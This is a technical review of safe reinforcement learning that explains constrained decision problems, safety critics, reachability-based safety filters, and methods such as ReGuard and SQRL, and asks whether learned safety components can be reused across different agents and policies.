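# Can safety knowledge be separated from a trained policy and reused across agents?

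## Policies, costs and critics

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn a task by trial and error while keeping the harm they cause within limits. The agent may be a robot, a driving program or a language model. Part of what makes it safe is often separate from its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. This part may be a function that scores harm, a model that predicts it, or a checker that blocks bad actions. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, point out that an agent has to visit unsafe states to find out which ones they are, so a robot that has learned not to fall has usually fallen many times. If engineers could reuse the learned part in another robot, that robot could avoid most of those falls. Whether an agent can reuse a learned part depends on which part it is and how the new agent differs from the old.

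### The constrained decision problem

A program steering a driverless car onto a highway picks a steering angle and an acceleration several times a second. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard mathematical description of such a situation, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the car and its neighbours are, how fast they move, how wet the road is) and a set of actions. The dynamics, P(s′|s,a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, however the car got there. A reward r(s,a) scores each step, here by progress along the road, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is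 the probability that it takes action a in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

For the merging car that is a bad recipe, since a policy trained on progress alone will cut in front of trucks whenever that saves time. The designer could subtract points for near misses, but would then have to decide beforehand how many seconds of travel a near miss is worth. A constrained Markov decision process keeps two separate accounts instead. A cost function c(s,a) says how harmful a single state or action is, whoever takes it: perhaps 1 for every step in which the gap to the nearest car is too small, and 0 otherwise. The designer then sets a limit d on the total:

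$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d. The mathematician Eitan Altman worked out the theory in 1999, and papers as recent as *SGPC* (2026) still start from this problem.

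The expected total depends on the policy π, because the policy determines which states the car gets into. The cost function c doesn't depend on π, so the same c gives different totals for different drivers. Much of the later disagreement arises because some people are trying to reuse the cost function and others the expected total.

Even c is harder to write than it appears in the example. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also uses a highway merge: a short gap is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather, while fast, sparse traffic in bad weather calls for a longer one. A cost function with a fixed ten-metre gap would assume the conditions of one particular road, so it could be reused for another driver on that road but probably not on a different road.

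The limit d applies to an average, so a policy can make one terrible merge in a thousand and still satisfy it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about industrial process control, where the temperature can sometimes exceed its maximum even when the expected cost stays under its ceiling. Liu and colleagues call such a limit soft, and call it hard when d equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, which is commonly zero. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, a condition that must hold at every step. Such conditions are hard to satisfy through learning, so engineers often enforce them with an external safety filter that checks each proposed action.

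A common way to solve the constrained problem is to train on the combined score r − λc, raising λ while the policy's total cost exceeds d and lowering it when the total is below d. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. Its value depends on the reward as much as on the cost. For example, deterring a policy from cutting in takes a higher λ when cutting in saves ten minutes than when it saves ten seconds. Someone who reuses a cost function on a new task can therefore keep c and d, but generally has to find λ again.

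### One step, a whole answer, and what comes next

If the car comes down a wet ramp much too fast, a crash may already be hard to avoid while the gap to the next vehicle is still large and the cost at this step is therefore zero. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) observe that robot failures typically build up over several steps. They therefore trained a model to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay upright over the coming steps.

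A model of this type is a safety critic, a learned estimate of the future harm that follows an action, given how the agent will act afterwards. Its usual form is

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\; s_0=s,\; a_0=a\Big]$$

A second critic can do the same for reward. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) builds on an algorithm that trains both critics at the same time.

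Srinivasan and colleagues train a critic using only a label for each step, an indicator I(s) that equals 1 if the robot has fallen or dropped its object and 0 otherwise. The critic's target is 1 in a failed state. In any other state, the target is the critic's own estimate for the next state and next action, multiplied by a discount factor. As this update is repeated over many recorded steps, the state just before a fall acquires a high value, then the state before that. The critic depends on a policy because a policy chooses the next action used in the target.

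Between the single step and the future lies the finished whole. A driving examiner might watch an entire merge and give it one mark. In language modelling that is the job of a reward model, a model trained on human or AI judgements to score answers. The most common type learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt x, of which a judge preferred one. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it models the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ as

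$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference matters. Adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction as it was.

A safety limit needs a fixed zero point. Comparisons alone do not provide one, because an answer can be ranked less harmful than another when both are unacceptable. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues therefore collected a second kind of label. Their annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Training on these marks places the boundary between safe and unsafe at a score of zero. The researchers call the result a cost model, but this report groups it with reward models, rather than with cost functions that score one step, because it scores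 complete answers.

Lambert lists critics separately and calls them value functions. A critic estimates the remaining return from a partly written text, and developers train it on the output of the model they are improving. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers, and its formula contains no policy, but a model still wrote those answers. Dai and colleagues retrained their reward and cost models in each of three rounds, using new answers from the latest version of the model.

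### Language models as policies

When a language model produces text, the model is the policy. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes one way to fit it into the framework. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics append that token to the text. The reward comes only at the end. Other work treats the complete answer as a single action that ends the episode. *CPGD* (2025) presents both descriptions.

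The choice of what counts as one action affects what a critic has to predict. If the whole answer is one action, nothing follows it, so the critic can predict only the answer's score, which is the same as judging the answer. Predicting differs from judging when someone wants to know, halfway through a paragraph, whether the model is going to write something harmful.

The constrained problem also applies to language models. Dai and colleagues first wrote it as a condition on every answer to every prompt, but found that hard to train for, so they limited the average score from their cost model instead. Their language model therefore has the same soft limit as the merging car. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), at least one later method replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

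When an agent uses tools, the effects of its actions depend on the world outside the model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a model that writes one answer with an agent that acts over many steps. The agent sees only part of the state of the world, can search and run commands as well as write text, and cannot be sure what will happen next. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds a price for each tool call and a hard budget, which is effectively a per-task limit on cost. The dynamics are the same for every model that only writes, because each action just appends a token. With tools, they vary from one environment to another, so the same command to delete a folder can be harmless in a scratch copy and serious on a live server.

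### What changes when a component moves

Four things can differ between the agent that a safety component came from and the agent that receives it.

The task can change, as when a car that learned to merge has to overtake. The reward is then different, but a collision is as bad as before. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a mild version of this change, in which a simulated four-legged robot learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and then had to run at 0.4. A new task nearly always changes the agent's behaviour too.

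Different policies can be used for the same task. For example, one driver might close in on a truck and then brake, while another closes in and keeps going. Both incur the same cost in the first second, but the harm that follows depends on what each driver does next.

The dynamics can change, as when a car tows a loaded trailer. A robot's dynamics also depend on its body. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) note in *CrossSafe* that arms with different link lengths and joints can move the hand along the same path while the rest of the arm passes through different space, so the same command can make one robot hit an obstacle that another clears.

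Finally, the new agent can optimise harder against the component. A program that practises a million merges to raise its mark from a driving examiner is likely to find whatever the examiner overlooks. A driver who only uses the marks to choose between two manoeuvres has less opportunity to do so. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compares two strengths of optimisation on robot policies that handle many tasks. In the lighter method, best-of-N sampling, the policy stays frozen and proposes N actions, and the robot executes the one with the highest critic score. In the heavier method, training changes the policy itself so that its actions score higher.

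The heavier method did clearly better in the researchers' experiments, including on tasks absent from training. This is weaker support for reuse than it may seem, because they updated the critic with new experience in every round, and the critic estimated task reward, not harm. A frozen critic from another agent would not get those updates. Best-of-N at least limits the robot to actions its own policy proposes.

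### What counts as successful reuse

Counting failures is not enough to judge reuse, because a car that never leaves the ramp has no collisions. Reuse succeeds only if the new agent fails less often than it would without the component, loses no more performance than its users can tolerate, and needs less data than it would take to learn the component afresh. Yang and colleagues offer measures for most of this. Their "safety jump-start" is how much closer the agent's expected cost is to the limit d in the first episodes than that of an agent trained from scratch. They also measure how much sooner the agent becomes safe, how much better it performs at the start, and how much sooner it reaches its best performance.

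The results of Srinivasan and colleagues show why a reused critic should be judged on both safety and task performance. With the critic, a four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning a faster gait, and without it about three times as often. In another test, a simulated hand had to rotate a cube further than before. It dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any rival method, but the unconstrained learner ended up better at the task. Whether that is a success depends on how serious a dropped cube is. The critic also had to learn from earlier failures, which are most worthwhile when several agents share the component. Yang and colleagues intend this kind of sharing for their cautious "guide" policy, which they train once and can then use to support several learners.

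Reusing old knowledge can also make new learning worse, which researchers call negative transfer. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a study of automated lane changing, adds that the practice an agent needs in its new setting can be dangerous. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) shows both harm and benefit from transfer. In one environment, all but one of the methods broke the cost limit after transfer, apparently because policies that had first learned without a limit adapted badly to having one. In another, agents trained directly on the hard version were too cautious, and those with earlier safety training made better use of the cost they were allowed.

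Researchers hold three broad views on how much safety knowledge can be reused. The first is that a separate safety component can serve any policy, because the agent's body and surroundings determine which states are failures and from which states failure is still avoidable. The second is that a safety judgement applies to only one policy, because the harm that follows an action depends on what the agent does next. The third is that separation works in part, for hazards that designers have named in advance and can track with tools such as successor features, which are a policy's expected future totals of chosen quantities.

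## The view that safety can be learned apart from any policy

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 30 metres away, on a road too narrow to turn. If it can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres and can stop 5 metres short of the wall. These calculations don't depend on where the driver was going or how the driver usually behaves.

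Researchers in safe control, the branch of engineering that keeps machines out of dangerous states, conclude from cases like this one that an agent's goals do not affect whether it can still avoid failure. If that is right, an engineer can learn once which states are dangerous and reuse the result for any agent with the same body in the same surroundings.

The argument uses two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, which here means the car has hit the wall. It is the same for both cars. The unsafe set contains the states from which the agent can no longer avoid failure. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, only the first car is in its unsafe set. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that a rule that only forbids the failure set at each step is not enough, because the agent may reach a state in which no action satisfies the rule.

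Control theorists call the unsafe set a backward reachable tube. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) computed this set for two simulated vehicles near the same round obstacle and found that it was larger for the less agile vehicle. This limits what an engineer can move from one machine to another. A device calibrated for the car with better brakes, if installed in the car with worse ones, would not brake until the wall was 25 metres away, and the car would hit it at about 12 m/s. A device calibrated for the worse brakes would only make the better car stop 15 metres short of the wall.

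### The safety value function

To compute the unsafe set, the designer first chooses a margin function ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from failure. It is negative inside the failure set. For the car it can be the number of metres to the wall. The safety value function is then

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

For each policy, consider the smallest margin that ever occurs when the policy is followed from state s. V(s) is the largest of these values across all policies. If V(s) is zero or more, at least one policy avoids failure forever; otherwise none does, and s is in the unsafe set.

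The safest policy for the car is to brake fully at once. The value is therefore d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the braking strength. This gives −10 metres for the first car and +5 metres for the second. When the value is negative, its size is how far past the wall the stopping point would be.

The formula for V takes a maximum over all policies π, so V, unlike an ordinary safety critic, is not tied to any one of them. It also contains no task reward. An impatient driver and a timid one therefore have the same V if they are in the same car at the same spot.

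The value function V measures only whether a crash can be avoided, so a driver who is looking at a phone can have a value of +5 and still crash. V is only useful together with something that can take over the controls, so the argument from safe control is an argument for safety filters.

Wind, worn tyres and other road users make the safety margin harder to predict. The usual remedy, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adopts, is to add an imaginary opponent. The agent picks actions to keep the margin large, while the opponent picks disturbances, within set bounds, to make it small. If the designer sets these bounds too narrow, the result is wrong about the real road, but if they are too wide, hardly anything counts as safe, and a robot among people may not move at all. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, recall prototype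 driverless cars that took the off-ramp because they could not ensure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway.

### Computing and learning the value

The smallest margin over the whole future is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step onwards, whichever is lower. The agent can't change the margin now. The best it can do is choose the action that leads to the next state s′ with the highest value:

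$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V(s')\Big\}$$

For a small problem, a computer can solve this on a grid. It starts with V = ℓ and applies the equation to every cell repeatedly, each time extending the estimate of danger one step further back from the failure set. Qadri and colleagues used 200 cells for each of the three variables that describe their vehicle (two for position, one for heading), or 8 million in all. Every further variable multiplies the size of the grid, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. A walking robot has many more, so engineers have to approximate the solution with reinforcement learning.

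The equation is a poor target for learning as it stands, because it has false solutions. Take a world in which the margin never falls below −100, and guess that V is −100 everywhere. The right-hand side then gives −100 everywhere too, so the guess passes, although it declares every state hopeless. In 2019 Fisac and colleagues removed this problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) recounts:

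$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V(s')\Big\}$$

Each update now includes a little of the true margin, which rules out the false solution. Each update also multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, so repeated updates lead to a single answer. This property is called contraction. One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. As γ approaches 1, the answer approaches the original V. For any lower γ, the discounted value is never below the true one, because ℓ(s) is never smaller than the minimum it is averaged with. The discounted value can therefore be too optimistic, and can be positive even in a state where failure is already unavoidable.

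*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) showed that a learner can make these updates without a model of the dynamics, as long as it is told after each action whether the system has failed. The paper's safety measure, which is related to V, measures how many available actions keep the system out of its unsafe set. In the paper's toy example, a spaceship hovers over a planet whose gravity is stronger near the ground. In the second-lowest state, the ship hasn't crashed yet, but its thrusters can no longer save it. One state higher, exactly one action still avoids a crash.

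In a continuous version of the spaceship problem, the estimate came close to the truth after 250 trials, 8% of which ended in failure. A simple simulated running robot also failed in 8% of 500 trials. Heim and colleagues do not guarantee safety until the estimate has converged, and they recommend the method for machines whose failures are costly but not critical. Facts about the world may be independent of the agent's goals, but someone still has to collect them, and for anything dangerous that requires a simulator that models failures accurately enough.

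### The three parts of a safety filter

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built an early version of such a filter for learning agents, which they called a shield. One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. From these rules and a coarse model of the tank, an algorithm works out which actions could lead to the tank overflowing or running dry. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6. The shield works regardless of what the agent controlling the valve is trying to achieve or how it learns, and it also works on an agent that has stopped learning. However, if the coarse model is inaccurate,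 the shield can be wrong too.

Hsu and colleagues show that shields and many later designs share a structure with three parts. The monitor judges whether the agent could still stay safe after a proposed action. The fallback policy is the policy that would keep it safe. The intervention rule determines what the machine actually does. In the least restrictive filter all three come from V:

$$\phi(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } V(s') \ge 0 \\ \arg\max_{a'} V(s'_{a'}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

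Here s′ is the state that follows the proposed action a, and s′_{a′} is the state that would follow an alternative action a′. At 20 m/s with the better brakes, this filter lets the driver do anything until the wall is about 25 metres away, and then brakes hard.

Their main theorem requires much less than a perfect V. If the fallback policy can keep the machine safe from where it starts, and the filter blocks every action after which the fallback could no longer do so, then the machine stays safe under any task policy, because the fallback can still take over safely at every step. A crude fallback, such as stopping, makes the filter block more actions but doesn't make it less safe.

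The prediction of future harm therefore still depends on a policy, but on the fallback policy rather than the task policy. The fallback stays with the filter when the agent changes, which is a good reason to expect the filter to keep working. This dependence also makes overestimating the fallback's safety the most dangerous error a filter can contain.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not reduce an agent's performance in the long run. It treats the filter as part of the environment in which the agent learns. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the agent. Since only safe actions are executed, that policy is also the best the agent can do with the filter. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, agents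 with a filter committed no violations during training and eventually performed at least as well as unfiltered agents.

The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the dynamics stay fixed, that every episode starts in a safe state, and that the filter stays on after training. Hsu and colleagues note that a perfect filter can't be computed for most robots of practical interest. The proof also covers only agents trained with the filter on. An agent trained without that filter may repeatedly propose forbidden actions, making the machine jerk back and forth between the agent's choices and the fallback's. The method in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) depends on using the same filter in training and deployment, because the agent learns to avoid needless overrides.

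*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) goes further and makes the filter's strictness depend on how confident the task policy is. In preliminary experiments with small race cars, the adjustable filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest one in unfamiliar conditions. The adjustment is useful because real filters, unlike a perfect one, leave a margin for their own errors, and knowing something about the agent helps to decide how large that margin should be.

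The most direct support for reuse across policies comes from robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) applied one type of filter to several such policies and tested eight combinations of policy and benchmark. The share of safe episodes rose in all eight, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. But the filter looked ahead using an exact copy of the simulator in which the robots were acting, and robots outside simulation have no exact copy of their environment.

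Learning safety separately can save training time even when nobody reuses the result. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter trained to stop a robot hand from dropping objects. Training the filter on top of a finished policy took about 4 hours, while retraining the policy itself would have taken 28 to 30 hours for most objects and 42 for a wineglass.

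### ReGuard: one filter around several language models

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed using safety filters on generative AI. In its example, an assistant's advice would later lead to a microwave accident, so a filter changes the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Text classifiers, by contrast, mostly assess the content of an answer.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind, called ReGuard, in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They started from a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and trained it with the discounted equation. The model takes a written description of the situation as input, and the scores it would normally use to choose the next token instead estimate the safety value of each action. The same network therefore provides both the monitor and the fallback. The monitor rejects any action with a negative score, and the fallback is the action with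 the highest score.

The main test is a simulated car that moves at constant speed past two round obstacles. At each step, a language model receives the distances and angles as text and answers with a letter for right, straight or left. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The car has no brake, so refusing to answer does not make it safer.

Pandya and colleagues first let ReGuard drive by itself. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A filter trained in the same way, but with full information about the world's state, reached the goal in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. Working from text thus lowered the success rate by about eight points. Five larger language models without special training did much worse. The best, GPT-5 with minimal thinking, succeeded in 39.5% of runs. However, all five are old by now, and the comparison with the full-information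 filter is more informative.

These figures describe ReGuard acting as the driver. For the driving tests, the researchers rewarded it for reaching the far end of the road as well as for avoiding failure, and they attribute the high success rate to the first reward. The driving filter therefore does not depend on any other agent's policy, but it does depend on the task, and it would need new training for a car with a different destination.

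The researchers then tested reuse by putting the same ReGuard around three Llama models of increasing size, without retraining it or accessing the models' weights. With each model, ReGuard achieved a higher success rate than any rival filter. One rival was Llama Guard, which normally classifies text. The researchers retrained it for driving on 200,000 examples, each labeled by whether the next step ended in failure.

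The retrained Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm, an option a moving car does not have. Its success rate was no higher than that of the models without a filter. The researchers then gave it a fallback policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when driving alone, a higher rate than ReGuard's. Success still hardly improved, because the monitor raised the alarm only when a crash was one step away, too late for even a good fallback to help much. Separating a filter from the agent it protects is apparently easier than separating the filter's monitor from its fallback.

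ReGuard's own monitor misses many of the actions from which its fallback cannot recover. The researchers checked what happened when the car took a proposed action and the fallback then took over. The monitor had approved 99% of the actions after which the fallback avoided failure, but also 44% of those after which it failed. The safety theorem of Hsu and colleagues requires the second figure to be zero, so it offers no guarantee here, and Pandya and colleagues claim none. Hsu and colleagues describe a possible repair, which is to treat a learned fallback as untrusted and simulate it before each doubtful action. This requires a reliable simulator during use as well as during training.

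The driving experiments tested reuse in the situation where the safe-control argument most clearly predicts success. The three protected models differ in size and skill, but they belong to one family, read the same descriptions and choose among the same three letters for the same car on the same road. It is encouraging that a learned filter that works from text succeeded here, but a different set of tools or a different road would have been a harder test.

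The second setting is an online shop. A cart holds up to ten items, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. An agent that removes cheap items first may, well before checkout, have too few removals left to get within the budget. The carts where this has happened form an unsafe set, even though no physics is involved. ReGuard, again acting alone, finished within the budget from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The Llama models did so from four or five. Eight carts are too few to show much, and ReGuard's lead over the best Llama model is only two carts.

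In the third setting, ReGuard wrote advice to a simulated human driver, played by another Llama model. The full-information filter supplied the correct steering choice, so ReGuard had to persuade the driver to follow it. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. When an agent acts through a person, that person's reactions are part of the dynamics, and advice that works on one driver may fail on another.

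All three settings have outcomes that are easy to simulate and score, such as a collision or the total of a cart. Pandya and colleagues name the need for a simulator as a limitation, and it is a severe one for many agents. For example, no simulator reliably predicts what happens after an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong client.

### Changing the limit, the actions or the body

Pandya and colleagues also trained each filter for one fixed definition of failure. Some changes to that definition don't require retraining. If the shopper's budget falls from $50 to $40, every margin and safety value falls by 10, so the old value function still works with the threshold at 10 instead of 0. But a new type of harm, such as buying something the user is allergic to, requires a new margin function and new training.

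Training a second filter for a new harm and running it alongside the first can fail even if each filter is perfect on its own. Suppose a car can avoid a truck only by swerving left and a cyclist only by swerving right. Each hazard taken alone has a positive safety value, yet the car is certain to hit at least one of them. The lower of the two values is only an upper limit on the value for both hazards together, so the designer generally has to compute the joint value from scratch.

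The set of actions matters for a similar reason. If a new agent has all the old actions and some extra ones, the maximum in V is taken over more actions, so V can only rise. The old unsafe set may then be too large, which makes the filter overcautious at worst, provided that its monitor can score the extra actions. ReGuard's driving monitor has scores for only three letters, so it could not score a command to brake. If the new agent lacks one of the old actions, V can fall, and the fallback may require an action the agent cannot take.

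Robots with different bodies combine both problems, since their dynamics and actions both differ. Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter for several two-armed robots and tasks, each time leaving out one robot and testing the filter on it. In one round, the filter trained only on arms with six joints and was tested on a robot with seven joints per arm, so its fallback had to command a joint it had never used. On average across the robots left out of training, the filter overrode 9.2% of control steps and the collision rate fell from 64.1% to 49.8%. The rate fell in 19 of 25 combinations of robot and task. Some knowledge of what is dangerous evidently carries over to a new body, but about half of the runs with the filter still ended in a collision.

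## The view that a safety judgement belongs to one policy

Two identical robots stand at the start of a ledge. A robot that turns onto it must then take three steps beside a drop. One robot is programmed to place each foot slowly, and it slips on 1% of steps. The other is programmed to hurry, and it slips on 20%. Both have the same cost function, which is 1 if the robot has fallen and 0 otherwise. But the careful robot falls with probability 1 − 0.99³, about 0.03, and the hurried robot with probability 1 − 0.8³, about 0.49. If the designer forbids any action that leads to a fall with probability above 0.1, the careful robot may turn onto the ledge and the hurried one may not.

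The safety value function gives both robots the same value because it assumes that the best available policy takes over. Most learned safety critics instead estimate what will happen if the agent keeps following its usual policy. On this view, a critic's score depends on both the action and everything that policy does afterwards, so there is no reason to expect the score to hold for an agent with a different policy.

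Srinivasan and colleagues write the estimate as

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

As before, I(s) marks the failed states. The policy π appears only in the choice of the next action a′, but each application of the equation adds another action chosen by π.

We can solve the equation for the ledge by working backwards from the far end. With γ = 1, the hurried robot has a 0.20 chance of falling when one step remains. With two steps left the chance is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36, and with three it is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.36 = 0.49. The same calculation for the careful robot gives 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The gap between the robots therefore grows from 0.19 with one step left to 0.46 with three.

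*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes a safe set, which contains the states where the constraints hold now, from each policy's feasible set, which contains the states from which the constraints continue to hold while that policy acts. If a driver is looking at a phone while approaching a wall but could still stop in time, the driver's current state is in the safe set but outside that driver's feasible set.

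A critic can also depend on a policy through its training data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem for a robot that handles a bag. The robot's critic predicts how far a dedicated safety policy can stay from failure, so in principle it could be used for any task. But if the critic is trained only on the safety policy's own experience, its data rarely includes actions such as dragging the bag along the table, because the safety policy may never grasp the bag. The critic's scores for these actions are therefore unreliable, even though a task policy does propose them.

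### SQRL: a critic for the policy it constrains

Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to reuse a critic from one task in the next, so they had to decide which policy's future it should predict. Their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), has two phases.

Pre-training happens where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator. The agent learns an easy task with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour as well as success, and the critic learns from the agent's failures. If the critic trained on everything the agent has recorded so far, its data would include the clumsy behaviour from the start of training. Suppose the records contain a careful first step on the ledge followed by two hurried ones. The critic would learn a risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.36, or about 0.37, for the careful step, and the limit of 0.1 would rule it out.

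The solution in SQRL is to train the critic under the policy that the critic already constrains. If ε is the highest acceptable risk, the constrained or "masked" policy is

$$\bar{\pi}(a\mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a) \le \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It keeps the original policy's preferences among the permitted actions and never takes the others. On the ledge, it can still take a careful step, which has a risk of 0.03 when followed by two more careful steps, but not a hurried step, which has a risk of 0.22 when followed by two careful ones.

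This definition is circular, since the critic determines the masked policy and the masked policy determines what the critic should predict. SQRL therefore alternates between having the agent practise the task and updating the critic from episodes run with the mask on. During pre-training, the agent favours permitted actions just under the limit, because these show most clearly where the boundary lies.

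The implementation departs from the definition in the critic's training target. Early in training, the critic rates most actions as dangerous, so the mask would also remove most of the safe ones. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect data with the masked policy but take the target's next action from the unmasked policy. The trained critic is a compromise between the two policies, so its score is not exactly the failure probability of either.

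In the fine-tuning phase, the agent starts the new task with its pre-trained policy. At each step it samples several actions, discards those with scores above the limit and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. An extra term in the training objective penalises the policy for proposing risky actions. The published algorithm doesn't update the critic in this phase.

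The mask makes transfer more plausible, because it forces the new policy to behave somewhat like the old one. But two policies can satisfy the same mask and still have different risks. Suppose the critic comes from the careful robot and a new policy slips on 8% of steps. Its first step scores 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02, or about 0.098, which is just under the limit because the critic assumes that two careful steps will follow. The second and third steps score lower. The mask therefore permits all three, and the robot falls with probability 1 − 0.92³, or about 0.22, which is more than twice the limit.

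Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent passes through during fine-tuning stays within the limit, but their assumptions exclude the ledge. They assume that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above ε, so the mask removes every action with an immediate risk. They also assume that the critic is exact, that the pre-training data cover everything the agent meets later, and that no state short of failure is a dead end. They say they do not make these assumptions in their experiments, so the evidence that SQRL works in practice is experimental.

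In the first test domain, the "drunk spider", an agent moves with random noise. It can reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round. With the critic, it fell into the lava in about 1% of cases while learning. It took the longer way with a limit of 0.05 and the bridge with a limit of 0.2.

In the second test, the four-legged robot had to run faster than before. The critic prevented about two thirds of its falls and made training faster and steadier over the 500,000 fine-tuning steps. Without a critic, the learner had large drops in performance when it tried unsafe behaviour and its episodes ended early. The researchers report that the method still worked when they raised the friction of the feet by 25%.

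In the third, the simulated hand had practised quarter turns of the cube and then had to rotate it a further eighth of a turn. The critic was overcautious, so the hand dropped the cube less often but its final performance was weaker.

These tests changed the task and, in one variant, the dynamics. The policy changed only gradually, because each agent began fine-tuning with the policy that had trained alongside the critic. The critic also had a short horizon. With the default discount factor of 0.7, a fall certain to happen in seven steps scores 0.7⁷, about 0.08, which is within a limit of 0.1. An episode for the four-legged robot lasts up to 500 steps. The critic's scores therefore depended on few of the policy's later actions, which may have made it easier to reuse.

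### Critics and danger signals for a new policy

A harder test is to train a critic under one policy and use it on another with no shared history. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) did this in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They first let the robot act at random and trained a critic on the results, using the same equation as SQRL. Next they trained a recovery policy to choose actions that this critic scored as low-risk. Finally they trained a task policy, with the recovery policy acting instead whenever the critic scored the risk of the task policy's proposed action above a threshold.

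The critic's estimate is wrong for the task policy because it assumes random behaviour after each action. On the ledge, such a critic would probably stop the careful robot from proceeding. Still, the supervised agent earned more reward and violated the constraints less often during training than an unconstrained one. The critic mainly needs to rank actions roughly correctly, and the designer can adjust the threshold if its scores are too high overall. Adjusting the threshold would not help with an action that is safe only if the agent acts competently afterwards, such as merging into fast traffic.

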